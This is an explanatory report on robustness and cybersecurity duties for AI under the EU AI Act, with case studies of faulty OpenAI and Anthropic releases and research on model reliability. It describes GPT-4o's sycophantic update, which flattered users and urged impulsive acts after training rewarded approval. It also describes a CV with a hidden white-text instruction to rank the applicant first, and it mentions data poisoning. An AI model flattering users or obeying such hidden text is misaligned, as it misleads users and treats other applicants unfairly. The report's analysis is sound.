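# Robustness obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI regulation

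## What robustness means and whom AI rules address

In AI regulation, robustness is the ability of an AI system or model to keep performing as intended when something goes wrong by accident, such as a badly scanned document or a faulty software update. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 according to the European Commission, requires products it classes as high-risk to be robust. These include hiring software, as Smuha explained in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). The requirement, in Article 15, applies to such software from 2 December 2027.

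A hiring tool may well run on a large language model that another company developed. The Act has separate rules for developers of these general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observed in their legal analysis of the Act that those rules contain no express duty of robustness. The company that sells the hiring tool must make it withstand ordinary errors, but the company that supplies the language model, which processes most of the text, has no equivalent duty. Judging whether that division makes sense requires knowing what counts as a robustness failure and where the model ends and the tool begins.

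### Accidents and attacks

Many things can disrupt an AI system without anyone intending harm. Noise is random error in the input, such as a scanner reading the "m" in a surname as "rn". Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine, whose images may look slightly different from those the software learned from. Another of their examples, a film recommender, can illustrate a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs. The service puts thrillers at the top of the page, customers watch them because they are there, and the service treats the viewing figures as proof that its customers like thrillers. The cause can also simply be a faulty update, such as a vendor's software change that makes a tool ignore the second page of every CV.

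Other disturbances are deliberate. An applicant might give the software an adversarial input by using white text on a white background to hide an instruction to rank them first. Poisoning corrupts a model's training data, as when a shop floods review sites with fake praise, knowing that a developer will collect the pages. Theft can be as simple as an employee leaving with a copy of the model's files.

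Machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" for resilience to both unintended problems and deliberate attacks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) divides the research literature into natural robustness and adversarial robustness. Article 15 of the Act calls the first robustness and the second cybersecurity. One paragraph covers errors, faults, inconsistencies and feedback loops, and a separate one covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. In the legal sense, robustness is thus resilience to unintended causes, while cybersecurity is resilience to deliberate attempts to alter, misuse or steal a system or model.

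The mismatch in vocabulary can mislead a reader of test reports. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image software as examples of robustness assessment. In one, researchers tried six kinds of adversarial attack on software that detects kidney cancer. In the other, they trained software to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American X-rays as well. Only the second study concerns robustness as the Act uses the term. Under the Act, the first concerns cybersecurity, even if a vendor presents it as evidence of robustness.

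The input alone may not reveal whether a failure is one of robustness or cybersecurity. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that ordinary text contains typing and scanning errors, and that attackers search for the small edits that do the most damage. Suppose a misspelt job title causes a hiring tool to misjudge an application. That is a robustness failure if the applicant was careless and a cybersecurity failure if the applicant had discovered that the misspelling helps, though the same repair might well fix both.

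### Measuring robustness

A common measure comes from research on image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested each model twice, once on a standard set of images and once on a set with a distribution shift. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the robustness gap:

robustness gap = accuracy on original test data − accuracy on shifted test data

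A smaller gap means a more robust model. Suppose a hiring tool sorts applications into "suitable" and "unsuitable" (the numbers here are invented). The vendor tests it on 1,000 typed CVs that recruiters have already judged, 200 of them suitable and 800 unsuitable. The tool finds 160 of the suitable applicants and correctly rejects 760 of the others, so it gets 920 decisions right. The vendor then repeats the test with 1,000 CVs that applicants photographed with their phones, in the same proportions. The tool finds 100 of the suitable applicants and correctly rejects 780 of the others, so it gets 880 decisions right. Accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, a gap of 4 percentage points.

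That looks reassuring, but accuracy is only one way of scoring those decisions.

| Metric | Typed CVs | Photographed CVs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Recall: share of suitable applicants the tool finds | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Precision: share of the tool's picks who are suitable | 80% | 83% | −3 points |

The tool is fragile when measured by recall, since it now misses half of the people it should find. It appears to have improved when measured by precision, because it picks fewer people and is right about them slightly more often. The tool itself is the same in both rows. An employer with too many applications might reasonably care most about precision, while a suitable applicant with only a phone would care about recall. Tamponi and colleagues make the same point with a video filter for children, where letting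 a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, and a shoplifting detector, where an operator may tolerate false alarms.

With real language models, the choice of metric also affects which one appears more robust. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with small changes. The heavier changes lowered overall accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than the smaller Qwen3-14B, but its negative log-likelihood, a score that rises as a model assigns less probability to the right answer, increased more. A customer who uses only the answers would call the larger model more robust, but one who also relies on the probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should check, might prefer the smaller one.

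Some researchers use a ratio instead of a difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. The invented hiring tool would score 88/92, or about 0.96. The two methods differ more when a model starts with low accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the Qwen family's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at a noise level of 70%. That is a drop of about 13 points, or about a third of where it started. For a model that started at 90%, the same drop would be about a seventh of its original accuracy.

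A gap also measures only the effect of the shift that somebody tested. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that resistance to artificial changes, such as added blur, often carried over little or not at all to natural variation between sets of photographs. Their evidence is from 2020 and concerns images, so it may not hold for today's language models. Still, it is a reason for caution when a vendor adds random typos to old CVs and presents the result as a forecast of how the tool will handle next year's applicants.

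### Robust, accurate and consistent

A model can be robust and still perform badly. In the invented example, a tool that rejected every applicant would be right 80% of the time on both typed and photographed CVs. Its accuracy gap would be zero, even though it would reject every suitable applicant. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) describes a milder version of the problem, in which a technique that closes the gap may also lower a model's accuracy.

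A less robust model can still be the better choice. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a distribution shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses more accuracy but is still right more often on the shifted data. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they use a large group of ordinary models to estimate how accurate a model should be on shifted data, given its accuracy on standard data. They call the difference between actual and expected accuracy "effective robustness". By this measure, many techniques that seemed to improve robustness had mostly improved general accuracy.

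A high headline score is therefore weak evidence of robustness for a buyer. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models on the task of identifying what a user's message is asking for. The model with the highest accuracy on one clean test set, at 71.8%, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model from the same developer. The comparison used only 500 messages and a single random set of typos, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

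Consistency is a separate property, which in the Act means steady performance over time. Under Recital 74, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, high-risk systems should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues interpret this as how much performance varies from one point in time to another. A hiring tool that scores 92% in January, 85% in April and 93% in July has a consistency problem, even if the vendor used the same kind of CV each time. The robustness gap would not reveal this problem because it compares performance on two kinds of data, not performance over time.

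Engineers also use "consistency" more narrowly, to mean that a system produces the same outcome when someone runs the same task several times. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term this way. Rabanser and colleagues compute consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four in five give 0.36. Five failures in five runs also give 1, so a high score does not mean that the system succeeds at the task.

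### The model and the product around it

Recital 97 of the Act states that AI models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The hiring tool combines the language model with the page where applicants upload their CVs, the software that turns a photograph into text, the standing instructions that tell the model what to look for, and the screen where a recruiter sees the ranking.

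The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A system is one or more models plus an interface, the configuration that connects them and any other components. Under this definition, the model includes a small add-on of extra trained parameters, which a company might use to adapt a language model to recruitment, but not standing instructions or a database that the software consults while running. Filters may or may not be part of the model, depending on whether they contain trained parameters of their own.

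The distinction matters because the same symptom can come from the model or from the software around it. If the hiring tool does badly on photographed CVs, the text-recognition software may be garbling the text before it reaches the model, and the vendor can replace that software. Or the text may arrive with a few ordinary errors that the model handles poorly. The vendor can then try to clean up the input or switch to a different model, but it usually cannot repair the model itself.

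Developers often blur the line between model and system by selling a model together with safety filters and standing instructions and calling the whole package a model. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward. They consider the exact boundary less important than ensuring that an identifiable party bears each obligation. AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, are easier to classify. The European Commission treats them as systems, typically with a general-purpose model inside, because they have an interface.

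### Who is who in the supply chain

The Act assigns duties by role, and Article 3 defines most of the roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. The company behind the language model is the model provider. The vendor that builds the model into a hiring tool is both a downstream provider and the provider of the finished system. A retailer that uses the tool to fill vacancies is a deployer, a term that excludes purely personal use. The applicant, who may lose the job if the tool misreads a CV, is the affected person, a term Article 3 does not define.

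One company can hold several roles. According to Recital 97, a model provider that sells its own hiring tool has the duties for both models and systems. A vendor that retrains somebody else's model can also become the provider of a new one. It is unclear how much retraining that takes, and Sun and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to the lack of a definition of "model".

### How product-safety law fills in the details

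For high-risk systems, the Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which also covers goods such as toys and lifts. Legislators set general requirements, for instance that a product must be appropriately robust, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, whose committees specify what to test and how. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not use one must show by other means that its product complies. In either case, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market.

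A useful robustness standard has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The vendor of a hiring tool can begin to answer both questions because it knows what the tool is for, and Article 3 defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. One customer uses it to sort CVs and another to translate contracts, so a robustness gap measured on the first task may be of little use to the second customer.

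## Two faulty releases and what tests show about model reliability

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each accidentally made a widely used model worse and then published an account of what went wrong. Both accounts are unusually detailed, but each company was describing its own mistake and chose which figures to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,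 which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the explanation is plausible but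 unproven.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results looked good in automated tests of maths, coding and general behaviour, and in an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some of the employees who tried it by hand said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

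The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Measuring a robustness gap would probably not have helped either, because nothing was wrong with the inputs and the model presumably flattered users just as much whether or not their prompts contained typing errors.

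Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, including hallucination and unreliability, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and it promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the faulty update in advance because it expected few people to notice it.

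### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

A few months later, the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models dropped for a month. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, attributes the drop to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, not to training.

| Bug | Began | Fixed on Anthropic's own service | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
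| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4–16 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for extremely long texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. At its peak, during one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud,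 the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's cloud had almost no misrouted requests.

The second bug was a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking one of the most likely. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

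The third bug appeared after engineers removed a workaround for an earlier one. Anthropic's chips handled some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, which could produce different results for which token was most probable. When that happened, the best token sometimes dropped out. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a different bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before it, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

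Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only in late August. It deployed the fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug first appeared. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, although it had by then published a post-mortem stating that the fix had not fully reached Amazon's customers.

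Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely reflected what users were seeing. The tests were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Three bugs were also producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. In addition, a fault that affects only 0.8% of requests lowers an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if it ruins every answer it affects. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

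These bugs make it harder to say what a robustness duty for models would cover. If a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, as Sun and colleagues propose, then most of what failed here was outside the model. The model provider still controlled it, since a company that rents access to Claude cannot inspect or repair Anthropic's servers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic published another such account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company reported that three changes had made Claude Code and two related products worse. Companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API, which lets other programs call the models, were unaffected.

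On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its tests, this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it tried to save money and time by deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour away. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it at every later step of the session, so Claude kept working without access to its reasons for earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more, which made its code worse.

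The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments hid it, and finding the cause took more than a week. The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

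Only the deletion bug was a malfunction in the ordinary sense. Anthropic intended the shorter reasoning, knew roughly what the tradeoff would be, and explained the change in the program. A customer whose code got worse in March might not care about the difference, but it would matter under a duty limited to unintended failures.

### Conversations spread over several messages

Experiments can measure how models cope with ordinary variation, such as users who do not explain everything at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message and split each into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until the boy is ready for his snowball fight, then supplies the numbers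 over the following messages.

The researchers ran every task ten times in each format on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. Putting the same pieces into a single message as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. Repeated runs also let the researchers separate how well a model can do from how much its results vary:

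unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

The 90th-percentile score, which represents good runs, fell by only 16%. Unreliability more than doubled, and scores on the same task could differ by about 50 points between a good run and a bad one. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then keep relying on it. Setting randomness to zero helped a great deal with single messages but left a spread of around 30 points in longer conversations.

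A simulated user who releases one fact at a time is rather artificial, but in a smaller experiment two models became unreliable even when the information came in only two messages. The test is lenient in one respect, because the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs in the end. The finding matters little for a hiring tool that submits a complete CV in one request, but more for a chatbot that interviews applicants.

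The problem persists in models newer than those of early 2025. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five scored lower when they received information in pieces, by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", so that it could not rely on its earlier mistakes. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this made 51% of the failed conversations succeed and 15% of the successful ones fail. It helped with calls to other software but generally hurt with programming, so it would be risky for a downstream provider to apply it to every task.

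Developers have better options, such as the training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026), which recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance but made the smallest model worse at responding to single messages. This is some evidence for placing at least part of a robustness duty on the company that trains the model.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when its average score hardly changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six from the Qwen 3 family, on several versions of the same factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5%, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all versions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 lost only 2.3 points while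 21.8% of its grades changed. Answers in that set were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. People who checked a sample of the rewordings agreed that 92% to 98% of them asked exactly the same thing as the original, so a few of the changed grades may reflect a changed question.

Such a model can change an applicant's result depending on whether they wrote "managed a team" or "led a team," and a vendor who looked only at average accuracy would miss this instability.

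*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures. It tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with about 20 rewordings of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. This is a very strict standard, because a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The low score is therefore compatible with a fairly small risk of failure on any one wording.

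Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain. This is partly a result of the measure they chose. Phi-4 started at 93.4%, so it had 93.4 points to lose and only 6.6 to gain. Relative to its starting score, it was more robust than the much weaker Mistral-7B. Under the strict standard, Phi-4 kept about 41% of its original score, while Mistral-7B fell from 48.4% to 2.8% and kept about 6%.

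### Agents that repeat a task

AI agents work in several steps and can fail at any of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks involving web browsing and files and on 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of the instructions, changed the names and formats in the data it received, and made its tools fail with 20% probability.

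Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. Rewording caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models. Results also differed between identical runs, even with the randomness setting at zero on models that allowed it. An agent may therefore solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt, for example by approving one customer's refund request and rejecting an identical one.

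The study used one set of supporting software for each group of tasks, and different software might have produced different results. Faulty tests can also make a model look unreliable. For example, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained.

### Whether capability brings reliability

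Over the 24 months the study covers, accuracy rose far more than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on the airline tasks and hardly any on the browsing and file tasks. Some components of reliability improved, as recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer of the airline's rules. Consistency across repeated runs improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Part of that may be an artefact, because a model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score.

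A more capable model can also lose more points in a longer conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, scored GPT-5 at 75.2 on the opening question and 59.0 by the third. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points but stayed ahead throughout. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so some of the drop may not reflect a loss of reliability.

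Other results favour capable models more clearly. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined how well models use evidence from a long conversation history. GPT-5 still correctly answered 94% of the questions it had got right without the long history. Its degradation score was 3.4%, compared with at least 43% for the open-weight models tested. Laban and colleagues likewise found that better models were steadier when they received a task in one message, but this advantage disappeared when the information arrived in pieces.

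Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly reliable. Below that point, more capable models usually fail less often overall, but a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a paraphrased or repeated request. Most of these experiments would also have missed the GPT-4o problem, because they mainly measure correct answers and completed tasks, and a model can do well on both while encouraging someone to make a reckless decision.

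### Detecting a change from outside

Customers have worried about unannounced changes to models for years. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this comparison took thousands of queries and covered versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Customers could not have used it to find out whether a supposedly fixed version had changed.

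Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to check whether a model has changed. They send it the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly from hour to hour, but a lasting shift means that something in the model or its infrastructure has changed. Checking every hour would cost about 14 US cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 model services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. None was among the 19 services from OpenAI, so silent changes are not universal. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for such services, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach did so.

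Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They looked for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, since even a tiny change to the model will affect which one it produces. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 inexpensive services. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a provider that had redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token it produced.

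Neither technique would have helped much in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both test for a lasting change that affects every request. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a customer who sent 24 test messages would have had about an 18% chance of encountering it. The deletion bug in Claude Code appeared only after a user had been away for an hour, and the API worked normally throughout.

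A business can instead rerun its own test cases, which at least measure what it cares about, but confirming a small decline takes many cases. The business would need roughly 1,800 cases before the change and another 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same cases both times reduces the number needed, but a small vendor may still struggle to collect enough examples with known right answers.

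Even a customer who detects a change may not learn what it was. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the shifts they had found. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

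## The robustness duty for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and the Act makes the provider of the system responsible for meeting them. The vendor of a hiring tool is therefore responsible for how the tool performs, even if the language model inside it changes and the vendor never finds out why.

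### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no numbers. Under paragraph 2, the European Commission is to work with metrology authorities (the public institutes responsible for measurement) and other bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Legislators therefore knew when they adopted the duty that there were still no agreed ways to measure compliance.

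Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this as leaving the choice of metric to the provider. The invented hiring tool described earlier lost only 4 points of accuracy on photographed CVs but 30 points of recall, so its vendor could report accuracy and leave out recall. Nolte and colleagues warn of this kind of "robustness hacking". Annex IV offers some protection because it also calls for the technical documentation to include accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It is unclear whether applicants who own a phone but no computer would count as such a group.

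The robustness duty in paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. For example, an applicant might upload the pages of a CV in the wrong order, or a connected calendar might supply dates in the American format. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures. An organisational measure could be a rule that somebody reruns the tests after every update.

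The same paragraph mentions redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup could be a second text-recognition program that takes over when the first one crashes. A fail-safe plan lets the system stop safely when it meets an anomaly or leaves its permitted operating conditions (Recital 75). The Act makes such plans optional, but the non-binding robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, concludes that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if its provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness. Stopping is not always safe, however, because a patient monitor that switches itself off leaves the patient unwatched.

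The last part of paragraph 4 covers feedback loops: if a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool retrains every month on the records of people the employer hired. It never receives data on how rejected applicants would have done, so an early mistake about people changing careers, for example, could reinforce itself. A tool with a fixed model falls outside this provision, although applicants may still learn which phrases it scores highly and fill their CVs with them. Nolte and colleagues argue that its provider may have to address this loop anyway, because it can reduce the accuracy that paragraph 1 requires.

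Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

### How attacks became a separate subject

The division between accidents and attacks came fairly late. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which Recital 27 cites and which Nolte and colleagues treat as the conceptual basis of the Act. The guidelines included resilience to attack under the principle of "technical robustness and safety" and did not use the word "cybersecurity". The Commission's 2020 White Paper still placed attacks under "robustness and accuracy".

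The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved resilience to attack under cybersecurity. Lawmakers considered extending Article 15 to general-purpose AI in 2022 and 2023, but the final version covers only high-risk systems.

Recital 27 still reflects the older meaning of technical robustness, which includes resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Recitals are not directly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice relies on them heavily when it interprets legislation, so a lawyer could use this one to argue that robustness includes resilience to attacks. The structure of Article 15 is better evidence, and it supports the narrower meaning, since it would make little sense to give attacks their own paragraph if the previous one already covered them.

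A conflict with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 may cause more practical trouble. That law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include accidents, and Nolte and colleagues point out that it and the AI Act use different concepts of cybersecurity. Yet under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the older law can serve as proof that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. For example, a certifier might examine how a hiring tool copes with an accidental server failure. The vendor could use the certificate for paragraph 5 but would still have to prove separately that the tool meets paragraph 4.

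### How much robustness is enough

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience "as possible", which sounds much stricter. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific meaning for robustness. On this reading, an appropriate level of robustness would be the highest possible.

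Articles 8 and 9 limit this duty, which would be open-ended if read literally, since a provider can nearly always pay for more tests. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process for identifying risks and choosing measures against them. Those measures must strike an appropriate balance between the Act's requirements, and they may leave some residual risk if its level is acceptable.

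The hiring tool's recall fell from 80% to 50% on photographed CVs. Better text-recognition software, which competing tools already use, would raise recall on those CVs to 75%. The vendor could hardly defend staying at 50%, because that software is part of the state of the art. It could close the remaining five-point gap by having a person read every photographed CV, but then the employer would gain little from the tool. The vendor might reasonably argue that the gap is an acceptable residual risk, especially if a recruiter checks the photographed CVs that narrowly miss the cut. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", so another vendor could stop at 70% and make the same argument.

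Balancing the requirements may also involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, although some researchers believe that developers can achieve both. Where the two conflict, "as resilient as possible" cannot mean maximum resilience regardless of accuracy, because Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

The required level of robustness can rise over time. Risk management continues after release, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reassess what level is appropriate. A level that was acceptable when the provider launched the system may no longer be enough once better components are widely available.

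The state of the art can also excuse a weakness that the whole industry shares. In the tests of 13 language models described earlier, rewording a question sometimes changed whether the answer was right. If every suitable model has this weakness, a vendor can argue that avoiding it is beyond current technology. Paragraph 4 weakens this argument because it applies to the whole system and also requires organisational measures. The vendor could run each CV through the model several times and send the ones with conflicting results to a recruiter.

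### Whether accidents deserve the stricter rule

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks but omits the words "as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer from this that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks. They suggest that a higher duty of care is justified for accidents because their causes are mostly within the provider's control, while outside attackers are harder to control.

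The faulty releases of 2025 fit this explanation well. OpenAI chose the training signals that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and Anthropic's own engineers introduced the errors in its servers. Ordinary errors also do not adapt to defences. If a vendor improves how its tool handles scanned surnames, the scanning errors will not change to get around the fix, as an attacker's methods might.

The explanation works less well for changes in the outside world, which the provider may not control. The vendor of a hiring tool does not choose which phones applicants use, and the maker of diagnostic software does not decide when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Paragraph 4 emphasises interaction with people and other systems, where the provider often has the least control. Some attacks, however, are easy to stop. For example, a vendor can remove white text from every CV before the model processes it.

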